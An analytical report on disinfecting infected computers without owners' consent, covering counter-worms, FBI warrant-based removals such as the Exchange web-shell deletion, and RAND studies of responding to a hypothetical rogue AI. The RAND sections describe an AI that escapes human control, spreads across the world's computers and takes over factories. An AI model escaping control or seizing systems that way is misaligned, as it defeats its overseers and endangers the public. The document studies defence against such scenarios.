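They also doubted that anyone could confine a repair worm to its intended machines. One earlier proposal would have limited such worms to approved parts of a network, but a laptop can pick up the worm there and carry it to someone else's network, much as an engineer's laptop brought Welchia into Bransfield's office. A wrong entry in an ordinary security scanner's list affects only the machines on that list, whereas a worm can spread the mistake to many more.

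Weaver and Ellis proposed patch management instead, in which owners install a small program that accepts updates from a central server. This system doesn't have to search for machines, so it can be faster than any worm, and it reaches only computers that have the program. For an organization like the Navy, it is clearly better than a counter-worm. But it does nothing for owners who never install the program, the people a counter-worm is meant to reach. Weaver and Ellis also conceded that patch management cannot reliably clean a machine once malware has disabled its defenses.

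Simulations can show that a plan fails even when the repair works perfectly, which nobody could have learned from Welchia. They are much less useful for predicting side effects. All vulnerable machines in the Weaver and Ellis model are identical, so the model can't show a patch breaking software that only some of them run, such as an old accounting package.

### Programs to hunt a rogue AI

The idea has since returned in discussions of AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the research organization RAND, considers an AI system that has escaped human control, is spreading across the world's computers and threatens a catastrophe. Vermeer looks only at responses that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might carry out quickly and alone. One of the three responses is to release other AI programs against the escaped system,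 and Vermeer describes two kinds.

"Digital vermin" would copy and modify themselves to settle in new computing environments, where they would use up the processing power the rogue AI needed but leave the AI in place. Vermeer compares this to introducing an invasive pest into an ecosystem. A "hunter/killer AI" would spread to the machines the rogue AI had reached, find it and eradicate it, as Welchia did with Blaster.

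Digital vermin would be considerably worse for owners than a counter-worm, because they are designed to waste resources, which was one of the complaints on Bontchev's list. Vermeer would prefer to include an off switch but treats it as optional, because the rogue AI might find it and because recovery could be a lower priority in such a crisis.

Vermeer calls these tools highly speculative. Nobody can yet specify most of the technical requirements for digital vermin, and a sufficiently capable AI might adapt and wipe the vermin out. Restrictions that keep a hunter/killer AI under control could make it too weak to beat an unrestricted opponent, while lifting them might create a second rogue AI. But its makers could give it whole data centers to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered devices. If capability depends on computing power, as Vermeer assumes,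 that advantage could be the kind of unmatched boost that Weaver and Ellis thought a late repair worm would need.

Shutting down the internet, the second option, would not require entering owners' computers, but it would cut off payment systems, public safety services and industrial plants along with the AI. Vermeer thinks the most practical target might be the domain name system, which translates website names into numeric addresses. Nine of the 12 organizations that run its central servers are headquartered in US territory. But other servers keep copies of the records, so it could take a day for most lookups to fail, and an AI could use the numeric addresses directly.

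Disrupting the routes between networks would require control over most of the largest internet providers, many of them abroad. Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet in any useful time, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organize its removal without the internet.

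Vermeer rates the AI tools as relatively more likely to work than a shutdown or the third option, a series of nuclear detonations in space to damage electronics. All three are poor options, and the ranking is based on reasoning about what each would require, since nobody has built or tested the tools. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as isolating part of a network, but suggests that cutting power to a group of data centers would probably be better than detonations where authorities can identify a specific target. Local measures also fit the publicly recorded AI agent incidents better, since none has involved an agent that spread across the world.

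### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also had people act out the decisions such a crisis would demand. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The 50 players acted as the US president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organizations. Analysts made up 11 of the 12 players in the third run, while all 11 players in the fourth had government experience.

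In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide, and are taking over factories. The agents' motives are unknown, and they do not communicate.

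In the first turn, the players' choices depended on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

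Attribution matters much less when police remove ordinary malware than when someone intervenes against an AI agent. Investigators can delete Gootloader from a server without knowing who put it there. Someone intervening against an AI agent may first need to know whether its operator intended the harm, has lost control of the agent or is also a victim.

The players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. In the second turn of every run, they also wanted to strike back at the AI but were unsure how. Their suggestions ranged from cutting off a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They recognized that a targeted shutdown would need help from the companies that build and run the affected systems, and that the government would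 depend on network owners for information about what the AI was doing.

Exercises like this are good for revealing what decision-makers will want to know, and all four groups struggled with the question of who was responsible. But the exercises are poor evidence that any response would work, since the players recommended actions without having to carry them out. The designers also decided beforehand that an AI was responsible and had already spread worldwide, and then told the players so, whereas officials in a real crisis might still be arguing about the cause after a week.

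Two of the groups also discussed what to ask of the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy potentially dangerous machines, while others warned that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Neither group settled the question. There was a precedent for civilian action in 2017, when BrickerBot's author disabled strangers' cameras and routers in case criminals used them.

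## Court records: how the FBI deleted web shells from private servers

In April 2021 the FBI deleted web shells from hundreds of privately owned email servers in the United States without asking the owners. A federal court in Texas had approved the operation, and the government published a redacted copy of its application within days. Unlike the people who wrote Welchia and BrickerBot, the FBI had to tell a judge beforehand which machines it would enter, what it would change and how it had tested the method. Prosecutors had spent ten years working out the legal route, starting with the Coreflood botnet.

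### Coreflood

Criminals used the Coreflood malware to record what people typed and steal from their bank accounts. It had infected more than two million computers, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. In April 2011 the department sued 13 unidentified operators and seized five command servers and the botnet's domain names. It also obtained a temporary restraining order under two civil statutes that let the government ask a court to stop fraud and illegal interception of communications.

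The order allowed a substitute server to answer the infected machines. Whenever a machine in the United States requested instructions, the server sent a command to stop Coreflood. The program stayed on the machine and started again at the next restart, so the server had to keep repeating the command.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Preliminary Injunction* (2011) restricted the commands that stopped Coreflood to computers reasonably believed to be in the United States. It also barred the government from keeping anything the machines sent except their address, the network port and the time. Where the FBI could identify owners, it planned to tell them how to opt out if they wanted to keep Coreflood running, according to Krebs on Security's *U.S. Government Takes Down Coreflood Botnet* (2011).

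The injunction allowed officials to send commands to hundreds of thousands of strangers' computers without a search warrant. The court cited special needs beyond ordinary law enforcement, including "community caretaking", a legal term for what police do to keep people safe rather than to solve crimes. It found that these needs made a warrant impracticable and that the measure was minimally intrusive. The reasoning takes up only two short clauses, and nobody argued the other side because the operators never appeared in court.

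The government was more cautious about removing Coreflood. In its *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), the Justice Department told the court it would uninstall the program only for victims who agreed in writing. It did not ask for the court's permission, because it thought the owners' consent made that unnecessary.

By mid-June the FBI had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to the computers of 24 victims, none of whom reported any ill effects, according to Krebs on Security (2011). The average was nearly 800 commands per victim because the victims were organizations. One hospital network had found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. The FBI had directly notified hundreds of victims, but only a small share had consented after two months of requests. Some of the others had probably removed the program themselves.

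The memorandum also contains a rough comparison group, because the substitute server sent no stop command to computers abroad. Between April 13 and April 22, the number of daily check-ins fell by nearly 90 percent in the United States and by more than 75 percent elsewhere. Much of the U.S. decline in check-ins would therefore probably have happened without the stop command. After the government seized the command servers, Coreflood could no longer update itself, and antivirus companies had time to catch up with it.

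The remaining difference is hard to interpret. The FBI's warnings had reached more victims in the United States than abroad, which could explain some of the difference. Check-ins are also an imperfect measure of infections, because a computer that restarts often sends several a day and one that is switched off sends none. Many office computers would have been off on April 22, which was Good Friday. The best evidence that the stop command helped is the hospital network's report that it could investigate and repair the damage without also having to stop an ongoing loss of data.

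### One warrant for computers in many districts

Prosecutors used civil injunctions partly because search warrants were impractical. With limited exceptions, a federal judge could issue a warrant only for property in the judge's own district, one of 94 in the country. Anthony Lewis, a federal prosecutor, writes in the Justice Department's *Cybercrime and Cyber Threats* (2019) that this restriction shaped the government's strategy of seeking injunctions. But the injunctions did not let investigators collect the contents of infected machines, which they might need to map a botnet before taking it down.

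The department proposed a change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure in 2013. The Supreme Court sent the amendment to Congress in April 2016, and it took effect that December. The table describes the main conditions in the new provision, Rule 41(b)(6)(B), and the powers it gives.

| Words of the rule | What they mean |
|---|---|
| "in an investigation of a violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5)" | Investigators must be pursuing a crime that damages computers, under one part of the federal hacking statute |
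| "protected computers" | Computers used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which covers practically any machine connected to the internet |
| "damaged without authorization" | Someone has impaired the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, for example by changing how the computer operates |
| "located in five or more districts" | The damaged computers are spread across at least five federal court districts, which investigators usually show from their internet addresses |
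| "any district where activities related to a crime may have occurred" | The judge must have authority in a district connected with the crime |
| "use remote access to search electronic storage media" | Investigators may examine the computers over a network |
| "seize or copy electronically stored information" | Investigators may take or copy data, inside or outside the judge's district |

To get a warrant, investigators must still show probable cause and describe specifically what they will search and seize, as the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains that they generally have 14 days to carry it out. They must also make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant, which they may send electronically. A court can let them delay that notice, usually for no more than 30 days after the search.

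### The debate over the amendment

The government's main argument for the change, set out in the Justice Department's *Ensuring Botnets Are Not “Too Big to Investigate”* (2016), was that investigators examining a nationwide botnet would otherwise have to file identical applications in as many as 94 districts at once. They might need a warrant just to learn which version of the malware a computer was running. Some people outside the department agreed, including Rosenzweig, who thought in *DOJ Seeks Broader Search Warrant Authority to Combat Botnets* that territorial limits fit poorly with a network that has no territory, and that the change was sensible as long as judges kept control.

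Civil liberties groups objected that one warrant could now cover a very large number of people. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposed Changes to Rule 41* (2016) argued that the new rule violated the Fourth Amendment's requirement that warrants specify the place to be searched. Other critics warned of "mass hacking" by the FBI, disliked the idea of searching crime victims' computers, or feared that investigators would accidentally damage machines.

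The Justice Department's *Additional Considerations Regarding the Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2016) replied that the amendment only settled which court could hear an application. It added that judges would still decide whether a particular search was constitutional, and that existing law already allowed one warrant to cover several places. This describes the text accurately but understates its effect. The same document warned that blocking the amendment would leave investigators with no practical place to apply. Giving them one will lead to more searches, even if each has to meet the old standard.

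The department answered objections to searching victims' computers by saying that the law already lets police search innocent victims' property, and that it would be strange to forbid them to search a crime scene. But a burgled householder has usually called the police, whereas the owner of an infected computer often doesn't know a crime has happened. The department's reply about accidental damage was more convincing. It accepted that every operation carries some risk, promised to test its tools before using them, and argued that investigators should weigh possible harm against the harm criminals were already doing.

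Prosecutors used the new rule against the Kelihos botnet in 2017. The Justice Department's *United States' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion* (2017) describes the warrant as a precaution, in case a court regarded the planned measures as a search or seizure of victims' computers. The FBI then redirected infected machines to its own sinkhole but did not remove the malware.

### The Exchange operation

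Microsoft Exchange is email software that many organizations run on their own servers. In January 2021, hackers began breaking into these servers through flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about. Microsoft disclosed the flaws on March 2, released patches, and attributed the attacks to a group it called Hafnium, which it believed worked for a government and operated from China. Other hackers then began attacking unpatched servers.

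The hackers left web shells so that they could return. The FBI agent's affidavit, included in the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), cites public reports that hackers may have compromised the servers of at least 60,000 Microsoft customers worldwide. That figure covers the whole wave of attacks, but the FBI targeted only the web shells that one early group had left on servers in the United States. The number of these web shells is blacked out in the public copy of the affidavit, but the Justice Department (2021) later put the number of affected computers in the hundreds.

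By then, Microsoft and other companies had released detection tools to help owners, and the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency had published a joint warning on March 10. Owners had removed web shells from thousands of computers. But a scan on March 31, four weeks after the disclosure, showed that many of the web shells the FBI was tracking were still there.

The agent believed that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove the web shells, because each shell had its own file name and location, which made it hard to find, and some owners lacked the skill to remove one. The scan supports the prediction, since these owners had not acted during a month of public warnings, but it can't show why they hadn't. The agent relied on training and experience to explain their inaction, and the affidavit does not mention asking any owner. The reason would have determined what help an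 organization needed, whether only a phone call because it had never heard of the problem or a technician because it had tried and failed to fix it.

To justify using the new rule, the agent argued that a web shell damages a server by impairing the integrity of its data and programs. Internet addresses and public registration records suggested that the servers were in at least eight federal districts, including Massachusetts and Idaho. Those records can give the wrong location, but the warrant covered only servers in the United States.

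The FBI planned to enter each server through the hackers' web shell, using its password. Investigators would save a copy of the web shell as evidence and instruct the server to delete the original. They had tested the deletion on an FBI server, where it removed the web shell without affecting other files or services. The FBI had also evaluated the code and given a "related briefing" to an outside expert.

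April Falcon Doss later wrote in Just Security's *We're From the Government, We're Here to Help* that an external expert had validated the method, but the affidavit says only that an expert was briefed, without giving the expert's name or opinion. A test on the FBI's own server is also limited evidence about hundreds of servers that different organizations had set up differently. Still, deleting one known file is much less risky than installing a patch, and no one is known to have tested Welchia even this much.

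One attachment to the warrant listed the web shells individually by location. Another allowed investigators to copy and delete those web shells but prohibited them from copying anything else or altering how the servers worked. They had 14 days, starting on about April 9, and could act at any hour.

The court also let the FBI delay telling owners until May 9, or until the delay was no longer needed, whichever came first. The agent had argued that the hackers might hear of the plan and change their web shells before investigators could delete them. On April 13, the department asked to unseal the documents because the operation had finished. The FBI then emailed owners whose contact details were public. For other owners, it asked companies likely to have their details, such as their internet providers, to pass the message on.

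The department announced that the FBI had copied and removed the web shells but had not patched the servers or looked for other malware that hackers might have installed. If an owner ignored the email, the server could therefore have remained open to the original attack, and another intruder might already have been on it. The operation removed one group's route back into the servers and left the other repairs to owners whom the FBI had described as unlikely to make them.

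### How a power to seize covers deletion

Rule 41 lets investigators search, seize and copy, but it doesn't mention deleting or repairing anything. To justify deleting the web shells, the government relied on another part of the rule, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Government Hacking*, which allows warrants for evidence of a crime and for property used to commit one. The affidavit described the web shells as both.

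The affidavit does not explain why seizing a web shell includes deleting it. When police seize a burglar's crowbar from someone's shed, the burglar can no longer use it. Copying a web shell gives police the evidence but leaves the shell on the server, so they have to delete the original as well to get the same result. The wording of the rule gives this reading some support, because "seize or copy" suggests that seizing a file involves more than copying it.

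The difficulty is that police normally seize things to use as evidence, and the FBI already had its evidence once it had copied the web shells. According to the affidavit, the purpose of deleting them was to stop hackers from using them to get back in and install more malware. Christopher Painter, a former cybercrime prosecutor quoted in CyberScoop's *DOJ’s Sandworm operation raises questions about how far feds can go* (2022), described a debate among lawyers over whether remote access is an appropriate tool for disrupting crime as well as investigating it. One court accepted the FBI's argument by signing the warrant, but judges do not usually write an opinion when they grant a warrant, so there is no published reasoning for another court to follow or reject.

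The seizure argument also limits what investigators can do. A criminal put the web shell on the server, so removing it resembles seizing a criminal's property. Installing a patch adds something to the owner's machine, and a patch is neither evidence nor a tool of the crime. This may be one reason the FBI left the flaws open, although the risk of breaking the servers would have been reason enough. A year later, according to the Congressional Research Service, prosecutors obtained a warrant against the Cyclops Blink botnet that also let them block remote access to infected devices. Blocking access is harder to describe as a seizure than deleting a web shell is.

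### Objections and replies

Some critics object to the FBI entering the servers at all. Shoba Pillay, another former cybercrime prosecutor, was not worried about privacy because a court had issued a warrant, but she asked CyberScoop whether it was "a bridge too far" for the government to go into private computers and delete things. The Justice Department's Adam Hickey accepted in The Record's *FBI, DOJ defend ‘offensive’ actions against Chinese, Russian operations* that touching an innocent party's computer is a serious matter.

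Doss defended the operation by comparing the web shells to armed bombs that a criminal syndicate has planted on private property in several states. In that situation, Doss argued, the FBI would go in and defuse them, especially if the owners could not easily find them. The comparison shows why an owner's failure to act should not decide whether the FBI steps in, since a web shell can also be used to attack other people. But it exaggerates the urgency, because the FBI ran its scan on March 31 and the warrant period began nine days later, which left time to call at least some owners.

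Hardly any owner would want to keep a web shell, so the main concerns are the server itself and the owner's right to decide who enters it. An owner may need the web shell to find out what the intruder did, and deleting it silently can hide the break-in, as Welchia's repairs could. The FBI reduced these problems by keeping a copy and trying to notify every owner, but an owner who missed the notice would have had less reason to investigate after the deletion.

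Another objection is that one warrant covered hundreds of owners. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2016) had argued against this kind of warrant in the case of Playpen, a child abuse website whose visitors' computers the FBI searched remotely. It called the warrant an unconstitutional general warrant, one that lets officers search without naming a specific target. It also argued that the mere presence of government malware on a computer was a seizure.

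The Exchange warrant is easier to defend against this criticism. It identified each web shell before the search, prohibited investigators from copying anything else, and required no new program on the server. In this respect, it resembles hundreds of narrow warrants combined into one. But the judge had to rely on a single affidavit for all the servers and could hardly consider whether one belonged to a hospital and another to a law firm.

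Scott Shackelford, a law professor, told CyberScoop that the amended rule let the FBI hack into computers at will, without a specific search warrant. That misdescribes the rule, which only gives judges the power to issue warrants. The same article noted that there were no known cases of the FBI using the rule without a warrant.

Critics also object that owners learned of the search only afterwards. The government replied that early notice could have tipped off the hackers. This is plausible, but the hackers already knew from Microsoft's announcement and the joint warning that defenders were looking for web shells. The Coreflood case offers a better argument for acting before asking owners. The FBI asked for consent before removing Coreflood, and two months later only 24 victims had given it. Investigators could wait because the substitute server kept Coreflood suspended. The affidavit describes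 no similar way to suspend the web shells, so the servers would have stayed open to the hackers while the FBI asked for consent.

When owners are notified only afterwards, the notice may not work. An unexpected email claiming that the FBI has been inside a company's server looks a lot like a scam, and a message sent through an internet provider reaches the owner only if the provider forwards it. The Justice Department did not report how many owners received or answered a notice.

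The last common worry is mission creep, in which a power gradually spreads to cases nobody intended it for. Shackelford feared that courts would become "de facto cybersecurity regulators" and that police in other countries would copy the FBI and go further. Within five years, a rule that lawmakers and judges had discussed mostly as a way to investigate botnets had become a way to clean email servers.

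One reply is that the alternatives would be worse. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues that police takedowns are typically more transparent and publicly accountable than classified military or covert operations, and less likely to provoke other countries. The published court file on the Exchange operation supports the point about transparency, since a covert operation would have produced no affidavit for critics to scrutinize.

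The Justice Department also argued in 2016 that courts could review a search afterwards, for example if prosecutors used the evidence at a trial. This safeguard is weak when the purpose of the search is to remove web shells. If the hackers are abroad and never face trial, no defendant will challenge the warrant. The server owners are not accused of anything, and an owner whose server still works has little reason to pay a lawyer to contest the search.

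Doss supported the operation but wanted the government to adopt and publish a list of factors to consider before seeking another such warrant. The factors suggested in Just Security include how widely people use the affected software, whether the problem has persisted despite an available fix, how precisely the government can identify each target, what testing or outside review it has done, and whether the situation is too urgent to ask owners individually. No law required the government to consider these factors in 2021. The Exchange operation does well on most of them, but the affidavit gives little reason for not asking at least some of the owners.

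### What the court file leaves out

Anyone can check from the Exchange file that the warrant was narrow and that investigators had considered the risk of damage. But the file's only account of what then happened on the servers is the government's statement, in its motion to unseal, that the operation had ended.

The judge had only the agent's view of what owners knew and could do. No owner was there to mention an unusual server setup, an investigation already under way, or a preference for cleaning the machine themselves. Warrant applications are normally one-sided, but in an ordinary case the person whose property police search may later get a chance to object in court.

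The reported results also come from the government. The department's announcement gives no count of deletions that failed on the first attempt, servers that had problems afterwards, or servers that hackers later broke into again. Pillay had heard of no pushback from earlier botnet takedowns, which is mildly reassuring, but an owner who did not know about the search could not have complained about it. The 24 Coreflood victims who reported no ill effects had all agreed to the removal and knew whom to call if something broke.

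Doss suggested asking the owners of the Exchange servers whether they were grateful or found the search intrusive. Neither the court file nor the department's announcement includes an answer from any owner.

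## Operation reports: what later police removals did

After the 2021 cleanup of the Exchange servers, the FBI and police forces in other countries cleaned home routers, ordinary PCs and websites. They began changing how some devices worked, which goes further than deleting an intruder's file, and they worked across borders much more often. In one week of June 2026, police cleaned nearly 15,000 websites around the world. The agencies usually report how many machines they cleaned, but they seldom report how many stayed clean.

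### From deleting files to changing settings

An early operation, in 2022, targeted Cyclops Blink, a botnet that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, used to control thousands of infected devices. The Justice Department announced that the FBI had copied the malware and removed it from the devices that relayed the GRU's orders, but that owners still had to fix the underlying flaw themselves. The warrant also let investigators block remote access to devices, which made it harder for the GRU to get back in before owners fixed the flaw.

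The FBI relied more heavily on such changes in December 2023, against the KV botnet. Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese state, had taken over hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. The group used them to hide the source of its attacks, including those on communications, energy, transport and water systems. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, the FBI deleted the malware and then cut the routers off from the botnet, for example by blocking traffic to the devices that controlled it.

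Most of the routers were Cisco and NetGear models so old that the manufacturers no longer issued security updates for them. Unlike Exchange server owners, who could install Microsoft's patch, the owners of these routers needed to buy new ones. Deleting the malware alone would have left the routers open to reinfection by the same attack, possibly within hours.

The FBI's protection lasted only until the router restarted, as Hajime's had on home devices in 2016. The department presented this as a way for owners to reverse the changes. It is a useful safeguard, because someone whose connection stops working will probably restart the router first, and that would undo the changes. But a restart for any other reason would also leave the router as vulnerable as before, and its owner might never have known about the protection or its loss.

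The repair therefore depended on the owner hearing about it and replacing the router in time. The FBI tried to notify every owner, directly or through internet providers, as it had after the Exchange operation. The department announced the operation at the end of January 2024, a few weeks after carrying it out, and did not say how many routers had restarted or been reinfected.

In April 2026 the FBI went into TP-Link routers on which the main damage was a changed setting. The GRU had used stolen passwords to get into such routers around the world and had changed their domain name settings so that its own servers answered when someone looked up a website. For selected targets, those servers gave false answers that led people to imitations of services such as Microsoft's webmail, and the GRU collected passwords and email.

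The Justice Department reported that the FBI sent the American routers commands to collect evidence, switch back to their internet providers' servers, and close the access route the GRU had used. The routers were in more than 23 states. Brett Leatherman of the FBI said that "sounding the alarm wasn't enough" given the scale of the threat.

This repair should last longer than the one on the KV routers. Owners can undo it with the reset button or through the router's settings page, but the department does not say that an ordinary restart would also undo it. The government tested the commands on the affected models with help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that works for the US government. This was somewhat better than the testing in the Exchange operation, where an unnamed outside expert had received only a briefing.

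### Why a changed setting matters more

Changing a router's settings is riskier for its owner than removing a web shell, because the owner may rely on those settings every day but has no use for the web shell. A business that manages its router from another office could lose access if an outsider blocks remote connections, as may have happened to some owners of MikroTik routers in 2018. The department reported that the 2026 operation did not affect the routers' normal functions. Testing on the right models makes that credible, though tests can't cover every owner's setup.

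Restoring a setting also requires deciding what to restore it to. The FBI chose the internet provider's servers, which is a sensible default, but some families use a different service, such as one that blocks adult websites. If the GRU had overwritten that setting, the FBI's repair would have removed the GRU's servers without restoring the filter, and the parents might have assumed it was still working.

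Notifying owners matters more when police change a setting than when they delete a file, because the changed setting can keep blocking traffic long after the warrant has expired. An owner who isn't told may spend an evening working out why a connection fails, or may undo the protection by accident.

The legal argument is also weaker, because closing the route a criminal used is harder to present as a seizure than deleting a web shell. A court approved both router operations, but neither announcement explains how a power to search and seize covers this kind of repair.

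### PlugX: letting each country decide

PlugX is malware for Windows computers. Mustang Panda, a Chinese hacking group, used one version to steal information, and the Justice Department alleges that the Chinese government paid the group to develop that version. This version could spread through USB drives, so it kept infecting new computers after the hackers had apparently stopped using it.

The copies all tried to contact a single IP address. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over that address and turned it into a sinkhole. Hundreds of thousands of different IP addresses contacted the sinkhole in the first weeks, according to *Unplugging PlugX*, Botconf's summary of a talk by Sekoia's researchers. The researchers regarded the botnet as "dead" in one sense, but warned that anyone who gained control of the sinkhole's address, or could intercept its traffic, could send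 commands to all the infected computers that contacted it.

PlugX had a built-in command that made it delete itself. Sekoia also worked out a more thorough method that would run new code on the computer and clean any flash drive plugged into it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that the campaign mainly used the simpler command because it was less intrusive.

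That choice left cleaned computers at risk of reinfection from flash drives. SecurityWeek pointed out that PlugX could survive on drives that weren't plugged in at the time, and on computers with no internet connection. Still, a drive may hold the only copy of someone's files, and it may belong to someone other than the computer's owner, so leaving the drives alone seems right for a first attempt.

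Sekoia offered its data to national authorities and asked them to decide on removal, although it could have sent the removal command to every computer that contacted its sinkhole. Its researchers called this approach "sovereign disinfection". Thirty-four countries asked for records of infected networks, 22 were interested in removal, and ten went through with it. Sekoia built a website where each participating country could select networks on its own territory. When a computer on a selected network contacted the sinkhole, it received the removal command. The Paris prosecutor's office and the French gendarmerie, a national police force, supervised the work.

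Infosecurity Magazine describes the campaign as technically straightforward but legally complex, and the legal complexity probably explains why twelve interested countries dropped out. The sinkhole sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses, an average of nearly 11 per address. Several computers may share an address, and some may have received the command more than once, so neither number is a count of cleaned computers.

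In the United States, the FBI tested the command and then obtained nine successive warrants, the first in August 2024. It probably needed so many because investigators generally have only 14 days to carry out each one. By the time the last warrant expired on January 3, 2025, the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. The FBI asked internet providers to tell the owners. Courthouse News reports that the command made PlugX delete the files it had created, stop running and then remove itself, without affecting the owner's files.

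These totals are small compared with the hundreds of thousands of IP addresses that had contacted the sinkhole. IP addresses overstate the number of computers, because many home connections change address regularly, but the campaign probably still left most infections in place. The first American warrant also came nearly a year after the sinkhole. That delay was tolerable because the hackers no longer controlled the sinkholed address and were not sending orders to the infected computers.

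### SocGholish: 14,971 websites in a week

The PlugX removal went only as fast as national legal systems allowed. Operation Endgame, a series of international police actions that began in 2024, has moved faster. It targets the malware that ransomware gangs use to get into their victims' networks.

In June 2026 it turned to SocGholish, which criminals had planted on hacked WordPress websites, including those of restaurants and garages. Visitors saw what looked like a browser update, and anyone who installed it gave the criminals access to their computer. The Dutch police report in *International law enforcement initiate hunt on malware group SocGholish* that they removed malware and back doors from 14,971 sites worldwide and informed the owners. Canadian, American and German police took part in the wider operation.

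*Operation Endgame* (2026), from the RCMP, Canada's federal police, credits investigators in Vancouver with developing the technique, using information from the Dutch. It also reports the "mass disinfection" of 2,488 computers, which the Dutch announcement does not mention, and says the technique will keep SocGholish from reinfecting the websites.

That is a strong promise, because the criminals also had passwords. Shadowserver used Dutch police data to send out a special report on about 1.4 million WordPress sites whose logins the criminals had. Police cleaned about 1 percent as many sites. Unless an owner changed the password, the criminals could log in again, and the police technique would have to stop whatever they installed next. It may stop SocGholish as it existed in June, but it is unlikely to stop a new version or a different group with the same password.

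The Dutch police seem to have understood this, since they urged owners to change their passwords, add a second login step and delete any administrator accounts they didn't recognize. Police could hardly have done these things for them. Changing a restaurant's password without warning would lock the restaurant out of its own website, and an account the police don't recognize may belong to the web designer.

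### Gootloader: the same method, with conflicting totals

Gootloader also depended on hacked WordPress sites, but its operators chose their victims more carefully. They got fake legal documents into search results, so that a lawyer searching for contract wording might download malware. Otto (2026) reports in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* that police in nine countries acted against Gootloader and two other malware networks in November 2026. The countries were the United States, Canada and seven in Europe, including Germany, Bulgaria and Moldova.

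The U.S. Department of Justice announced the removal of Gootloader malware from over 100 servers, while Operation Endgame, the police forces' joint website, reports 681 cleaned websites. Both figures may be right, because one server can host many websites and the American figure may not include everything done abroad.

The FBI's *Gootloader Malware Using SEO Poisoning and Compromised Websites to Gain Initial Access* (2026), a warning to companies issued four days after the announcement, reports that the FBI had identified more than 1,000 infected WordPress sites by October. If the police and the FBI were counting the same kind of site, more than 300 remained, though some owners may have already cleaned theirs.

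The Shadowserver Foundation handled part of the notification privately, through internet providers and national response teams, as it had for Sality. After the SocGholish action, it had offered to put recipients of its report in touch with the investigators, which gives a suspicious owner some way to check that the message is genuine.

A warning sent through an internet provider may have to go through several parties. The provider may know only the hosting company that rents the server, the hosting company may know only the web designer, and the designer may no longer work for the restaurant whose website is on the server. The Justice Department's announcement gives no figure for how many warnings reached someone who could act on them.

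The department's total of $28.8 million in losses is roughly $650,000 for each known American victim. The FBI describes a similar sum, over $28 million, as ransom payments. If both figures refer to the same money, the total leaves out lost business and the cost of rebuilding systems, and the real losses were higher.

The figure covers ransomware attacks since 2018. It is a good reason to act against Gootloader, but nobody can tell from it how many attacks the removal prevented, particularly as ransomware gangs can buy access from other criminals.

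### Did the Sality operation touch victims' machines?

CrowdStrike altered the infected machines, but only in a limited way, by changing the contact list that each one kept. *Peer Pressure* (CrowdStrike, 2026) explains that on August 31, 2026 the security company began getting the machines to replace the real entries with its own servers. It could not reach machines behind firewalls directly, so it had to wait for them to make contact.

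The list was part of the malware and of no use to the computers' owners, so changing it was much less risky than changing a router's settings. But CrowdStrike left the malware in place, and Sality can spread without receiving commands. It attaches itself to programs and travels through shared folders and removable drives, so a machine cut off from the botnet can still infect others.

Owners may also keep losing money. For the past eight years, Sality has mainly been used to install a program that replaces copied cryptocurrency addresses with the attacker's, so that payments go to the attacker. The operation stopped the attacker from sending anything new, but CrowdStrike warned that malware already on the machines was still active. The operation therefore protects other people more than it protects the owners.

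The legal basis is less clear than for the router operations. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* mentions the seizure of domain names but no warrant for altering the lists. CrowdStrike compares its technique to the one used in 2017 against Kelihos, where prosecutors obtained a warrant as a precaution. They may have obtained one for Sality too without announcing it.

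### Machines in other countries

A police force that cleans a computer abroad usually has neither the owner's consent nor any authority there. In the PlugX campaign, the consent that mattered was that of the authorities in the computer's country. The FBI has tended to limit its operations to computers in the United States. In 2026 it sent commands only to TP-Link routers there, although the GRU had stolen passwords for thousands of such routers worldwide.

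If another government agrees to a police operation on computers in its territory, that removes the objection that foreign police intruded there. It doesn't replace the owner's consent or give police powers they lack under their own law. Herpig and others doubted that the German part of the Emotet operation was legal under German law, and a foreign government's agreement could not have resolved those doubts.

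The legal position on SocGholish is less clear. The Dutch police reported removing malware from sites "worldwide", but they did not name the law that let them change websites outside the Netherlands or list the countries they had asked. *Operation Endgame continues* (2026), from Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, describes other actions that week and names authorities from eight countries as planning them. The sites with stolen logins were in 187 countries and territories. If the cleaned sites were spread even a tenth as widely, police changed websites in countries that had no visible part in the operation.

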